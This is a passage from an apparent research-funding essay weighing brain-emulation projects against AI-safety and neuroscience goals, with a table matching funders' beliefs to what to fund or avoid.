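Another reason to fund this research, besides safety, is that it could teach us about the brain. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published the views of scientists who value emulation for this reason. One of them, the doctoral student Davy Deng, thinks the most scientifically grounded route starts with a small worm. A funder who wants better neuroscience can support that work even if human emulation comes too late to affect AI.

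| What the funder believes | Fund | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation will come too late | Small grants at most | Large programmes justified by AI safety |
| Partial emulations will make AI more dangerous | Efforts to delay AGI, research on raising human intelligence | Projects aimed at a human emulation, especially models of how neurons learn |
| Alignment needs a better understanding of social drives | Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, including their chemical signals | Working out how the cortex learns |
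| A long slowdown is likely and leaks are manageable | Scanning, update rules and animal tests together | Human scans before animal tests succeed |
| Emulation is worth pursuing for neuroscience | Wiring, recordings and perturbation tests in worms, flies and fish | Human projects that run ahead of the animal evidence |

These positions conflict most sharply over grants for research on update rules. A funder could start with rules for the hypothalamus, where the results would reveal more about social drives than about general learning. Work on the cortex could wait until a slowdown was in force and the funder had a credible plan for keeping the results secure.
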